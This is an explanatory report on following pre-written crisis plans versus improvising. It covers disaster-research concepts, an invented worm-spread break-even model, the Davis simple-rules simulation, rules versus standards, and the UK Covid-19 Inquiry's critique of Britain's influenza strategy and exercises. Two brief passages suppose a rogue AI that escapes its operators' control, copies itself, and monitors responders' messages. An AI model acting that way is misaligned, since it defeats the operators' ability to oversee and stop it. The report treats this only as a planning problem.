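# Pre-written response plans versus improvisation when a crisis differs from the planned threat

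## Response plans, improvisation and how a crisis can differ from the plan

Governments, companies and emergency services write plans for the crises they expect, but the crisis that arrives is often different. The UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024). Its only pandemic strategy, published by the Department of Health in 2011, was for influenza. When a coronavirus arrived in 2020, the country had no system that could test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected at scale, which is necessary to contain such a disease early.

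A response plan is a document, written before a crisis, that sets out who will do what, with which resources and on whose authority. A playbook is a short response plan that lists actions step by step for one type of incident. A misfit is a difference between the planned threat and the actual one that makes some planned action useless or harmful. Responders who notice a misfit have to choose between following the plan and improvising, usually in a hurry and with poor information.

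Sociologists and emergency managers have argued since at least the early 1970s about whether to follow a pre-written plan or improvise when a crisis differs from the one planned for. They have mostly considered floods, hurricanes and explosions. The same choice now arises with rogue AI, which is an AI system that acts outside its operators' control and may copy itself to other computers. Planners have very few past cases of rogue AI to forecast from, so an incident is likely to differ from the plan in some way.

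### The parts of a plan

A response plan has six parts: a forecast of the threat, a trigger that starts the response, a list of actions, the resources for those actions, a chain of authority and a rule for stopping. *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) guide for state and local planners, covers most of them under headings such as planning assumptions, assignment of responsibilities, and direction and control. In a crisis, any one of these parts can be wrong for the situation while the others still apply.

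The forecast can be wrong in many ways because hazards differ in many ways. Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps (1972), in *A Perspective on Disaster Planning*, list predictability, frequency, controllability, speed of onset, length of forewarning, duration, and the scope and intensity of the damage. A flood usually builds slowly, gives considerable warning and spreads over a wide area, whereas an explosion gives almost no warning and severely damages a small area. If a town has planned only for floods and its chemical works explodes, the sandbags are useless, and so is every step the planners scheduled for the hours before the water arrived. Planners can guard against this with an assumption check, an observation named in the plan that shows one of its assumptions to be false. For example, if the flood plan assumes a day of warning, a river already over its banks at the first alert would show that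 this assumption is false.

Hurricane Sandy, in October 2012, exposed a flaw in tying warnings to a storm's classification. That classification determines which warnings go out and who issues them, as Earth Magazine's *A hurricane by any other name* explains. Computer models predicted that Sandy would become a post-tropical cyclone, a different but still dangerous type of storm, before it reached land. Under the rules at the time, responsibility would then have moved from the National Hurricane Center to local Weather Service offices. According to an official assessment that Climate Central reported, emergency managers and at least one governor strongly preferred a type of warning that would not change midway, so the Weather Service issued no hurricane warnings north of North Carolina. Scientific American described much confusion among officials and the public as a result. NOAA, the Weather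 Service's parent agency, later announced a new policy allowing the center to issue warnings for such storms in the next hurricane season.

In the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the problem was the plan's list of actions. BP had planned to clean up any spill at sea with skimmers, which collect oil from the surface but cannot close a well. McEntire, Boudrot and colleagues recount in *Planning and Improvisation in Emergency Management* that the drilling equipment failed far below the surface and more than 100 million gallons of crude oil escaped. Engineers had to devise a way to cap the well while the oil was still flowing.

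A plan can fail even when the forecast is good, as happened in New Orleans in 2005. Researchers had warned of the flooding that followed Hurricane Katrina, and the city had a detailed plan for evacuation and shelter. The disaster researchers Tricia Wachtendorf and James Kendra, writing for the Social Science Research Council, collected early press accounts of what went wrong. According to these accounts, officials had buses but no drivers. The chain of authority did not suit the crisis either, because FEMA waited for specific requests from state and local officials when communications had failed and those officials did not know what to request. Truck drivers hired by FEMA to carry ice reportedly reached their destinations and called the head office for advice instead of unloading. The usual remedy for such delays is pre-authorization, which gives responders permission to act before a crisis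 begins.

Planners probably give the least thought to the rule for ending an emergency response. A coastal town's earthquake plan might, for example, send residents home an hour after the shaking ends. But aftershocks can strike the same area repeatedly, and an earthquake can cause a tsunami that arrives several hours later, so the rule could bring people back to the shore before the wave hits.

### Hazard-specific and common demands

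A crisis that differs from the planned threat rarely makes the whole plan useless, because much of the work in an emergency has little to do with the particular hazard. By 1972, the Disaster Research Center, then at Ohio State University, had studied more than 100 community disasters in seven years. In a report that year, the sociologists Dynes and Quarantelli, who worked at the center, and their colleague Kreps drew on those studies to make a distinction that the field still uses.

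They called one group agent-generated demands. "Agent" means the hazard, such as a flood or a fire, so "hazard-specific demands" is a plainer name. These include warning, preparation before impact, search and rescue, care of the injured and the dead, food and shelter, repair of essential services, protection against further threats and keeping order. The hazard determines which of these demands arise and what form they take. For example, an explosion leaves no time for warning, while a slow flood may not trap anyone under debris.

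Response-generated demands, or common demands, by contrast, exist because people are responding at all. In the sociologists' view, the response is often as much a source of problems as the disaster itself. Dynes and colleagues name five such demands: communication, continuing assessment of the situation, mobilization of people and equipment, coordination, and authority. If two hundred volunteers turn up at a flood or a fire, somebody has to know they are there, decide where they would be useful and have the authority to send them.

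For a planner who doubts the forecast, this is useful. Money spent on radios and a clear chain of authority will probably pay off whichever hazard turns up, while money spent on sandbags pays off only in a flood. All-hazards planning applies the idea by building the plan around tasks that most emergencies share, instead of one scenario. FEMA gives the example of floods, wildfires and chemical releases, any of which may lead a town to order an evacuation and open shelters. Its guide puts such shared tasks in a base plan and leaves the peculiarities of each hazard to annexes. (The example also shows that the 1972 division is not a clean one. Shelter is on the sociologists' hazard-specific list, yet a great many hazards require it.)

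All-hazards planning can become too general to prepare for any particular threat. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) gives an example from Wales. The Welsh Government's corporate risk register named pandemic influenza in 2014, but by 2019 it had no specific entry for it and covered every kind of civil emergency with the phrase "disruption event". The government's most senior official later conceded that the risks had been too general and had probably given false assurance. A risk register differs from a response plan, but planners who write for all hazards face the same temptation to be too general.

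Dynes and his co-authors also limited their claim. They had concentrated on natural disasters and expected the lessons to carry over wherever emergencies share common elements, but they added in a note that emergencies of conflict, such as riots, differ in important ways. When the threat is a hostile person, or an AI system with access to its operators' messages, responders still need to communicate and coordinate, but such a threat, unlike a flood, may monitor the ordinary channels and use what it learns.

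### Sensemaking and the three degrees of improvisation

Improvisation means devising and carrying out, during the crisis, a response that the plan did not specify. For example, responders improvise if they have to find a backup site because the plan lists none, but not if they move to one that it lists. *Improvisation in Public Administration* adopts management researchers' definition of improvisation as the convergence of design and execution. This convergence makes improvisation risky because responders have little or no time to test an idea before they depend on it.

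People must recognize that a plan no longer fits the crisis before they can improvise sensibly. Sensemaking is the process by which people under pressure work out what is happening and revise that view, a concept developed mostly by the organizational theorist Karl Weick. It went badly during Hurricane Katrina. CNN compared its transcripts of what officials, evacuees and its own correspondents had said during the flood, and found very different accounts of security, conditions at the convention center and the hospital evacuations. Amtrak said an offer of a train had been rejected, while the mayor said he had not known of any offer.

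Wachtendorf and Kendra write that an improviser in these conditions has to determine whether any plan covers the situation, whether anyone can still carry it out, and whether it suits emerging needs. Their three degrees of improvisation, which McEntire and colleagues summarize, correspond closely to the ways of answering no to these questions.

In reproductive improvisation, the plan still fits the crisis, but the disaster has destroyed the means of carrying it out, so responders recreate what they lost. On September 11, 2001, New York City lost its emergency operations center at 7 World Trade Center and had no backup facility. Officials set up a replacement in the Police Academy library and later moved it to a pier on the Hudson River.

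Adaptive improvisation starts from a plan or capability that does not quite suit the situation. The US Coast Guard's response to Hurricane Katrina is a reasonable example. Its crews operated outside their normal scope in a flooded, hazardous city and, by one estimate, rescued more than 22,000 people.

Creative improvisation starts without a plan. New York's harbor community had never planned for an evacuation of the city by water, but on September 11 ferries, tugs and dinner-cruise boats carried hundreds of thousands of people away from Lower Manhattan.

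The upper two degrees, adaptive and creative improvisation, overlap because McEntire and colleagues count a response as adaptive even when responders drop the existing plan for an entirely new approach. On that reading, the distinction depends on whether a relevant plan existed and is a poor measure of how inventive the responders were. BP had a spill plan, so capping its well would count as adaptive even though the engineers had to devise the method during the spill.

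### Three views of what plans are worth

Defenders of plans point to speed, coordination and accountability. McEntire and colleagues cite research that responders who follow an existing plan react faster and coordinate better, with fewer casualties and less damage. Plans also let people draw on expertise they lack, so an emergency manager can lead much of the response to a hurricane without being a meteorologist. If a plan assigns each major task to a named office, people can later ask that office why a task was not done, and FEMA lists accountability among the things that planning should establish. Improvisation can also get people killed. McEntire and colleagues say this may have happened at the World Trade Center, where some responders came without being called and started work without telling the commanders.

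The evidence for this view is weaker than its popularity suggests. According to the same chapter, most studies of planning consist of interviews with individual emergency managers or anecdotes about what worked. Not everyone accepts speed as the measure of a good response, either. Dynes and his colleagues thought an appropriate response was far more important than a fast one, and wanted planning to delay impulsive reactions.

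Critics reply that a plan fixes attention on the wrong threat. Every plan rests on assumptions, and people who rely on one tend to look for signs that fit it and miss those that don't, so they correct course late, when the problem is harder to solve. Gary Webb and François-Régis Chevreau argue in *Planning to improvise* that crisis planners keep to centralized command and control, which discourages the creativity that decades of disaster research have found important.

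Some of the damage from a wrong forecast happens before the crisis, because the forecast shapes what a government buys. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticized Britain's reliance on a single scenario partly for this reason, since a country that expects to cope with the effects of influenza has little reason to build a large system for stopping a virus from spreading. Improvisation in March 2020 could not easily make up for the laboratories that had not been built in the previous nine years.

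A third group holds that planning makes good improvisation possible. On this view, the document matters less than the process of writing it, during which people from different agencies learn what the others can do. In the SSRC essay, Wachtendorf and Kendra cite New York's operations center as evidence. The city had no plan for losing the building, but years of joint exercises, and the preparations for the Y2K computer bug, had given its agencies a shared idea of what such a center was for. The pier that became the replacement was already due to host a bioterrorism drill on September 12. Plans also help more directly, because handling expected problems smoothly frees people to work on unexpected ones. This view is now close to official doctrine in the United States, where FEMA's guide says plans "are not scripts".

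New York is a favorable case, however. The attack destroyed the operations center but left most of a large, wealthy city functioning, whereas Katrina disabled communications across New Orleans. Comparing the two therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from planning.

In *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management*, Kendra and Wachtendorf argue that improvisation is a distinct capacity and not merely a product of good plans. They also object to treating it as a sign that somebody failed to plan. They describe planning as covering "what ought to be done" and improvisation as covering "what needs to be done". If they are right, an agency that only rehearses its plan does not train its ability to improvise.

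## When starting with the plan beats improvising, in theory

Defenders and critics of plans disagree partly about quantities, such as how likely the plan is to work and how much time responders lose if it doesn't. A small model can show how these quantities combine. The model and its numbers were invented for this report.

### A break-even probability

Suppose a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, has infected 100 machines when the first alarm sounds. The number doubles every D hours, so after t hours it is 100 × 2^(t/D). The harm is the number of infected machines when responders stop the worm.

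The responders have a playbook for worms. Its main step is to block the channel such worms usually spread through, which they can do at hour a. With probability p, this stops the worm. Otherwise the plan doesn't fit, perhaps because this worm spreads through a different channel, and the responders have to devise a remedy themselves. If they had improvised from the start, they would have stopped the worm at hour b. Because they tried the plan first, they stop it at hour b + d, where d is the time lost to the failed attempt.

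In multiples of the worm's initial size, the expected harm is:

- starting with the plan: p × 2^(a/D) + (1 − p) × 2^((b+d)/D)
- improvising from the outset: 2^(b/D)

Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = (2^((b+d)/D) − 2^(b/D)) / (2^((b+d)/D) − 2^(a/D))

Responders do better to start with the plan if they think its chance of working is above p*. This threshold is the extra harm from a false start divided by the difference in harm between a plan that fails and a plan that works.

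Let the plan act at hour 6, improvisation succeed at hour 72 and a false start cost 24 hours. If the worm doubles every 24 hours, a successful plan stops it at about 119 machines, improvisation stops it at 800, and a failed plan followed by improvisation stops it at 1,600. The break-even probability is about 0.54, so a plan with an even chance of working is not quite good enough. (Counting the total hours that machines spend infected, instead of the final number of machines, gives the same p*, because the constants cancel.)

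A plan written for one threat may work against another, especially if most of its steps meet the common demands that Dynes and his colleagues identified. The probability p is therefore not the same as the probability that the forecast is right.

### Growth rate and the cost of a false start

With these numbers, fast growth weakens the case for starting with the plan, even though the plan acts 66 hours sooner than improvisation. If the worm doubles only every 240 hours, p* falls to about 0.29, because a successful plan saves about 21 machines and a false start loses only 9. With the fast worm, a successful plan saves 681 machines but a false start loses 800.

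Fast growth raises both figures, but not equally. A successful plan can save at most the harm that improvisation would have allowed. The harm from a false start has no such limit, because the worm keeps doubling while responders work out that the plan has failed. If they notice within 6 hours instead of 24, a false start with the fast worm loses only 151 machines, and p* falls from 0.54 to about 0.18.

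What matters is how long the false start lasts compared with the doubling time:

| Doubling time | p* if a false start costs 24 hours | p* if it costs 6 hours | p* if it costs a quarter of the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 hours | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 48 hours | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 24 hours | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 12 hours | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The faster the threat grows, the more reliable the plan has to be to beat improvising, if the delay stays the same. Fast growth favors the plan only in the last column, where responders notice a misfit sooner when the threat grows faster.

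Speeding up the plan's execution helps little. If responders could block the channel at the alarm instead of six hours later, p* for the 24-hour worm would fall only from 0.54 to 0.53. p* cannot fall below 1 − 2^(−d/D), however early responders carry out the plan, and this limit is one half when the false start lasts one doubling time. An agency whose plan is already reasonably quick would therefore gain more from noticing failure sooner, for example with an assumption check.

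Epidemic models show a similar sensitivity to delay. Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, asked when a government should restrict contact between people if it can do so only for a limited time. With figures resembling those for COVID-19, in which each case initially leads to three more, a well-timed 28-day intervention cut the peak share of the population infected at once from about 30 percent to under 15 percent, but starting a week late barely lowered the peak. The best starting time usually falls during near-exponential growth, so a small timing error makes a large difference to the number of people infected. Mistiming did more harm in faster epidemics.

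Starting a week early also worsened the outcome in that model, because the disease rebounded when the restrictions ended. The worm model has no such rebound, since its remedy is permanent. But starting early did less harm than starting late, and it postponed the highest peak, which left time to correct course. Morris and colleagues also propose weak, long-lasting measures to slow the growth and so reduce the harm from errors in timing. This would help the worm's responders whichever choice they made. If a weak measure stretched the doubling time from 24 to 48 hours, improvisation would stop the worm at 283 machines instead of 800, and p* would fall to 0.40.

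The delay d depends partly on how people diagnose a problem while acting on it. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009) presents a simulation model of this process. The model is based on data from 39 anesthesia residents who faced a simulated patient with a breathing problem, according to *From the Archives*, the abstract of a later poster on the same work. In their account, people act, interpret the results and develop diagnoses, and feedback among these activities determines when they can adapt. Treating d as fixed is therefore a simplification. A failed plan may even save the improvisers some time, because if the worm keeps spreading after one channel is blocked, they know to look elsewhere.

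### Planned actions that do damage

So far, the plan's only drawback has been the time it takes. But many emergency measures also do harm. For example, blocking a channel may stop a hospital's laboratory from sending test results to its wards.

Let c be the damage from the planned action, measured in multiples of the worm's initial size. If the action does this damage whether or not it works, c is added to the numerator of p*. With a 24-hour doubling time and a 24-hour false start, a c of 3, equivalent to 300 infected machines, then raises p* from 0.54 to about 0.74. If the action does the damage only when it fails, p* rises to 0.62. When the damage occurs either way, noticing failure within 6 hours brings p* back down from 0.74 to 0.54.

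Growth rate also affects how much harm a plan can do and still be worth using. Against the slow worm, which doubles every 240 hours, even a plan that is certain to work saves only 21 machines, so a measure that does as much harm as 300 infections is never worth taking. Against the fast worm, a plan that is certain to work is worth using if it does less harm than 681 infections. A fast threat can therefore justify drastic measures that a slow one would not, provided responders have good reason to think the measures will work.

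### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is probably improvising in parallel. An organization with enough people can have one team carry out the plan while another looks for a different remedy. If neither team hinders the other, a failed plan causes no delay, and the threshold p* is zero for a harmless plan. For a plan that does damage, p* is still above zero, about 0.44 in the example above. In practice, the two teams may need the same experts, and the planned action may destroy evidence that the improvisers need.

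Responders also rarely know p. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which of two worms they face. The average is 0.5, slightly below the break-even point, so if they had to choose at once, they should improvise and expect 800 infections. But if three hours of investigation would identify the worm, they could then follow the plan or improvise accordingly, and expected harm would fall to about 582 machines even after allowing for the delay. The simple formula omits this third option of investigating first, which is worthwhile only if the investigation is short and likely to identify the threat.

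The model also assumes that improvisation always works, which makes improvisation look better than it is. If improvisation failed one time in five, and the worm reached 6,400 machines whenever it failed, p* would fall from 0.54 to about 0.26. The lower figure assumes that trying the wrong plan first doesn't change the odds that improvisation will work afterward. Those odds may be worse if the team is tired and has used up its supplies on the plan.

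A threat also cannot double forever. If only 1,000 machines were vulnerable, a false start would cause at most 200 more infections than improvising from the outset, and p* would be about 0.23. The argument for caution about the plan is therefore strongest when a threat can still grow a lot.

### Plans that leave some steps open

The worm's responders choose between a complete plan and no plan, but most real plans specify some steps and leave others to the people on the spot. Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham (2009), in *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules*, simulated organizations that work this way. They were studying business strategy, so the organizations pursue opportunities instead of fighting threats.

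Each opportunity in the simulation has ten features, each either a 1 or a 0. The organization approaches it with a rule that has one place for each feature. Some places specify a 1 or a 0, and the number of these is the amount of structure. The rest are question marks, where the organization improvises by guessing a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. If enough of the ten resulting actions match the opportunity, the organization captures it and collects a payoff.

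The organization is limited to 2,800 units of attention in each time step. A fixed action uses 1 unit and an improvised action uses 10. An opportunity the organization misses stays available for about 20 time steps on average, so the organization can try again with new guesses. Each run lasted 200 time steps, and Davis and colleagues averaged the results of 30 or 50 runs for each setting.

In the basic experiment, performance was best with three fixed actions out of ten. It fell with more or fewer, but more steeply with fewer. Fixed actions save attention that the organization can use to make more attempts, which partly makes up for the opportunities that don't fit a rigid rule. Davis and colleagues conclude that too much structure is safer than too little.

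They then varied four properties of the environment one at a time. Raising velocity, the rate at which new opportunities arrive, improved performance. Raising complexity, the number of features an organization must get right, lowered it. Neither changed the best amount of structure. Raising ambiguity, the share of features the organization misperceives, lowered peak performance and widened the range of structures that did about equally well.

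Only unpredictability changed the best amount of structure. Davis and colleagues measured unpredictability with a formula from information theory, U = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability that a feature is a 1 or a 0. When 1 and 0 are equally likely, U is 1 and the opportunities have no pattern. They plotted one setting with U = 1 and a more predictable one with U = 0.72, which corresponds to a split of about 80 to 20. As U rose from 0.72 to 1, the best amount of structure fell, and the range of amounts that worked well went from broad to narrow.

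This result arises partly because the rules have the same mix of 1s and 0s as the opportunities. With an 80 to 20 split, a fixed action therefore matches 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a guess. When U is 1, both match half the time, so the fixed action's only remaining advantage is that it uses fewer resources. A fixed action that doesn't match also stays wrong however often the organization applies the rule, while a guess can come out differently on the next attempt.

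But improvisation did not work well in the unpredictable setting either. Organizations made large mistakes at every level of structure, and those with very little structure used up their attention before they got enough actions right. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend a few simple rules for such environments, rather than none.

They interpret these results with a formula in which performance is ln(ux)/(ux), where x is the amount of structure and u is unpredictability. The best amount of structure is e/u (e is about 2.72), which falls as unpredictability rises. They do not claim to derive the formula from the simulation, and it matches the simulation imperfectly. In the formula, the highest possible performance is 1/e at any level of unpredictability, but they report that organizations capture fewer opportunities when the environment is unpredictable.

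The advice to err toward structure needs care when applied to crises. In the simulation, higher velocity means that opportunities arrive more often, not that a single problem grows while people deliberate, so the velocity result does not contradict the worm model. A missed threat may also keep spreading, whereas the only harm from a missed opportunity is wasted attention.

More importantly, the simulated rules already suit their environment, at least roughly. In a technical appendix, Davis and colleagues leave the effect of a mismatch between structure and environment to future work. Their finding therefore supports more structure when the planners' assumptions are roughly right. It is little evidence about a detailed plan for the wrong threat, where fixed actions could do worse than guesses.

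### Fixing the content before or after the event

Planners still have to decide which steps to fix in advance. Legal scholars have long studied a similar choice between rules and standards. Lawmakers can set a speed limit, which is a rule that defines in advance how fast is too fast. Or they can require drivers to travel at a reasonable speed, which is a standard, and leave a court to decide afterward whether a driver met it.

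*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create because someone has to work out their content beforehand, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who later judges the conduct. If people can find out what a rule requires at lower cost, they are also more likely to act as the lawmakers intended.

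A dam's emergency plan might order the keeper to open the spillway when the water reaches 30 meters. Engineers may need months to settle on that number, but the keeper can apply it in seconds. A plan that orders the keeper to open the spillway "when necessary to protect the dam" is quick to write, but it leaves the keeper to do the engineering alone during a storm. The keeper may also hesitate, because an inquiry could later decide that opening the spillway was unnecessary.

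Creating a rule takes effort once and saves effort each time the rule is used, so rules suit situations that come up often and seem less suited to a rare crisis. Still, a decision that responders will need only once may be worth making in advance if it is hard to make and the threat is growing fast, because an hour of thought does far more harm during a crisis than before it. While responders to the 24-hour worm deliberate, the number of infected machines grows by about 3 percent an hour. Courts, by contrast, can usually take their time deciding what a standard requires.

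Rules also cover some cases they should not and miss others they should cover, which lawyers call over- and underinclusiveness. The 30-meter rule would make the keeper flood the valley even if the water was about to stop rising at 30.1 meters, and do nothing if a crack opened at 25 meters. Flooding the valley unnecessarily resembles the damage c from an unnecessary planned action in the worm model. Ignoring the crack is closer to a false start, because the keeper loses time waiting for a trigger that will come too late.

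Kaplow separates when people settle a law's content from how complex that content should be. Planners can easily confuse the two if they assume that the alternative to a crude instruction is to leave the matter to judgment. The dam's engineers could instead set one water level for a sound dam and a lower one for a cracked dam. The keeper would have to check for cracks, but the engineers would still have chosen both levels before the storm.

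## What the COVID-19 inquiry found about Britain's influenza plan

The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011) concluded that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading, so the country should prepare to treat the sick and keep essential services running. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted the same strategy. Ministers abandoned it during the COVID-19 pandemic and had nothing ready to replace it.

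Baroness Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, identified four major flaws in the strategy in *Module 1 report*, the inquiry's first report. The planners had given too little thought to prevention, had prepared for only one type of pandemic, had not worked out which responses would be proportionate to which threats, and had no effective economic and social strategy. Only one of these flaws concerns the choice of influenza, so her best-known finding, that Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic, describes just part of what went wrong.

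### The planned pandemic

The planners worked from a "reasonable worst case" based on the influenza outbreaks of the twentieth century. Up to half the population would develop symptoms, in one or more waves lasting 15 weeks. Between 1 and 4 percent of those people would need hospital care, and up to 2.5 percent would die if no treatment worked. Hallett calculates that this would mean up to 837,500 deaths in the 2020 population of about 67 million. The planners thought a pandemic this widespread and this severe was fairly improbable. They asked local authorities to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

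The planners had not underestimated how bad a pandemic could be. Their worst case involved more deaths than COVID-19 has caused in the UK, and they warned that it was dangerous to presume future pandemics would resemble the mild swine flu of 2009. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* attributes the strategy to a belief that the effects would be mild, but the figures don't support that reading.

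Much of what the planners wrote about transmission also applied to COVID-19. They expected the virus to spread through droplets and contaminated hands, noted evidence that fine airborne particles might matter more than scientists had thought, and recognized that people with few or no symptoms might infect others. They were less accurate about who would be most at risk. They thought older people might have some immunity left over from a similar virus, which would put children and younger adults at relatively greater risk, but COVID-19 mostly killed older people.

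The most important assumption was that trying to halt the spread would be, in the Department of Health's words, "a waste of public health resources and capacity." The planners reasoned that influenza causes symptoms within one to four days, so each round of infection follows quickly on the last, and that in 2009 the virus had spread widely before international authorities heard of it. They also cited modeling in which a 90 percent cut in air travel to the UK delayed the peak by only one to two weeks, and even a 99.9 percent cut might gain only two months. Two months would have been valuable in 2020, when Britain had to build a testing system, but the planners did not have such a system in mind.

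### The planned measures compared with COVID-19

The plan divided the response into five phases: detection, assessment, treatment, escalation and recovery. During assessment, health workers would look for cases, ask them to isolate and give antiviral drugs to some of their contacts. When cases with no known source began to appear, the response would move to the treatment phase.

| Measure | In the 2011 strategy | During COVID-19 |
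|---|---|---|
| Hygiene and staying home when ill | Advice to the whole public | Fitted, but did not control the virus alone |
| Antiviral drugs | National stockpile of two influenza drugs | Did not fit: the drugs block an enzyme that the coronavirus lacks |
| Antibiotics | Stockpile for bacterial complications | Fitted, for patients who had such complications |
| Vaccine | Expected four to six months after scientists isolated the virus | Fitted in principle, but the first doses came about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome |
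| Masks | Stockpile for health and care workers, none for the public | Fitted in part: governments later required face coverings in shops and on public transport |
| Borders | No closures and no screening of arrivals | Did not fit: the UK introduced quarantine for arrivals in June 2020 |
| Large gatherings | No restrictions expected | Did not fit: governments banned them in March 2020 |
| Schools | Some local closures early on, then open unless the impact was very high | Fitted poorly: schools closed to most pupils in March 2020 |
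| Extra deaths | Local plans for more burials and cremations | Fitted |
| Testing and contact tracing | In the initial phase only | Missing at the scale required |

Where governments reversed a planned measure, as with schools, ministers evidently thought the plan no longer fitted the crisis. They may have been wrong, and researchers still disagree about how much some of these restrictions helped.

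The planners also expected people to follow official advice voluntarily. They listed legal powers for an extreme case, including a 1984 public health act that let ministers make regulations against a threat "such as SARS", a severe disease caused by another coronavirus in 2002 and 2003. Ministers used this act in March 2020 to order people in England to stay at home, but the strategy contained nothing about using such powers for a lockdown. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that there were no guidelines on when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectations of what it would achieve.

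The largest gap was the lack of a system to test, trace and isolate people beyond small outbreaks. After the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, the National Health Service (NHS) in England set up a program for dangerous infectious diseases. It included four treatment centers for airborne diseases, each routinely providing two beds. Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling outbreaks, planned for a few hundred cases. Its former chief executive, Duncan Selbie, told the inquiry that mass testing and mass contact tracing had never been part of its plan.

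Such a system is hard to expand. In one exercise about a coronavirus outbreak, 50 confirmed cases had about 650 possible contacts, or 13 each. At that rate, 5,000 new cases a day would give tracers 65,000 people to find every day. They would also need enough laboratories to identify the cases.

Hallett found that officials had planned separately for pandemic influenza and for dangerous new diseases. The influenza planners expected enormous numbers of cases but did not try to stop transmission, while the program for dangerous diseases was designed to stop it only on a small scale. Neither prepared Britain to stop transmission on the scale that COVID-19 required. In her view, if officials had considered the two together, they would have had a tracing system ready to expand.

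The planners claimed that their plans could be adapted to other diseases, and gave SARS as an example. Hallett quotes this as evidence that they intended the strategy to be flexible, but her quotation stops at the name of the disease. The original sentence continues "in health care settings, with an altogether different pattern of infectivity". The planners therefore seem to have had hospital outbreaks in mind, rather than a coronavirus spreading through the whole population.

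### Exercises Cygnus and Alice

The government's main pandemic rehearsal was Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the NHS, the devolved nations, eight local emergency forums and six prisons. They worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, during a fictional influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

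The Cygnus exercise showed that the NHS, social care and the services that handle deaths could not expand enough to meet the demand. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed a great deal of support to take them. Participants also relied on their memories of 2009 instead of consulting the plans. During the exercise, officials asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, supposedly to save more lives. He refused, and they later wrote new protocols for such decisions. The exercise report concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

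But the scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic. This suited a strategy based on the assumption that containment was hopeless, and it meant participants could not test that assumption. Hallett notes that they had no chance to practice stopping or suppressing the virus at the start, and that the exercise covered only influenza.

Exercise Alice, in February 2016, came closer to what happened in 2020. It dealt with an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, with 50 cases and 650 contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak, during which the authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone. It did some of the work, but by 2020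 it had produced neither the South Korean paper nor a plan for quarantine.

In February 2017, as part of the follow-up to Cygnus, a ministerial committee agreed that officials should consider keeping non-essential workers at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics and look at more radical ways to control transmission. The government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board the following month to carry out improvements, but the board's work plan omitted all three ideas.

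The board then lost its staff to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. It did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and the ministerial committee above it never met again. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. Hallett doubts that Brexit fully explains the delay, because the board was already going to miss its deadlines.

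No British exercise combined the scale of Cygnus with the kind of disease in Alice. As a result, before COVID-19 nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown.

### Four failures behind "the wrong pandemic"

The phrase "wrong pandemic" combines several failures that call for different remedies.

One error was forecasting an influenza pandemic. Preparing for influenza left Britain with antiviral drugs that did not work on the coronavirus and with hopes of an early vaccine. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that the wrong forecast was a much smaller error than the "flawed doctrine" of managing a disaster instead of preventing it. He was responsible for the strategy for the 18 months before the pandemic, so he had a reason to blame a doctrine he had inherited.

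His distinction is also less clear than it sounds, because the planners based the doctrine largely on how fast influenza spreads. In 2005 England's Health Protection Agency concluded that tracing, quarantine and voluntary isolation could control a SARS outbreak even without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment, so planners who expected a coronavirus would have had good reason to try containment. The wrong forecast therefore probably did more damage through the doctrine than through the choice of drugs.

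The plan was poor even for influenza. The planners did not mention suppression, which means restricting contact so severely that infections fall. Their table of responses often only described what would happen. In a severe pandemic, for example, hospitals would "only provide emergency services", but the table did not specify who would close the other services or in what order. The Treasury had no plan for the economic effects of any pandemic. Cygnus, an influenza exercise, had exposed a serious shortage of capacity.

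The planners may still have been right that nobody could contain influenza. Hallett criticizes them for failing to examine the question, and that criticism can be right even if their answer was correct. But it is hard to believe that ministers would have accepted 800,000 deaths from influenza either. They would probably have considered a lockdown then too, with just as little preparation.

Hallett also concludes that the strategy was never properly tested. The swine flu pandemic came before it, Cygnus covered only part of it, and the government dropped it in 2020 before anyone could see how it worked in practice. This slightly weakens the criticism of the plan's quality, since nobody knows how it would have performed against the threat it was written for. The department had not revised the strategy since 2011. Officials recorded in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh",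 by which they meant minor changes. Patrick Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser, suggested that such documents should carry an expiry date.

The government's last failure was to abandon the strategy without a replacement. The planners had written that officials should update their assumptions as evidence arrived, but according to Hallett the government took a new, untested approach instead of adapting the strategy. Christopher Wormald, the senior civil servant at the health department, told her that the program for dangerous diseases had run alongside the influenza strategy. She replied that if ministers abandoned the strategy when COVID-19 struck, there was in reality no strategy.

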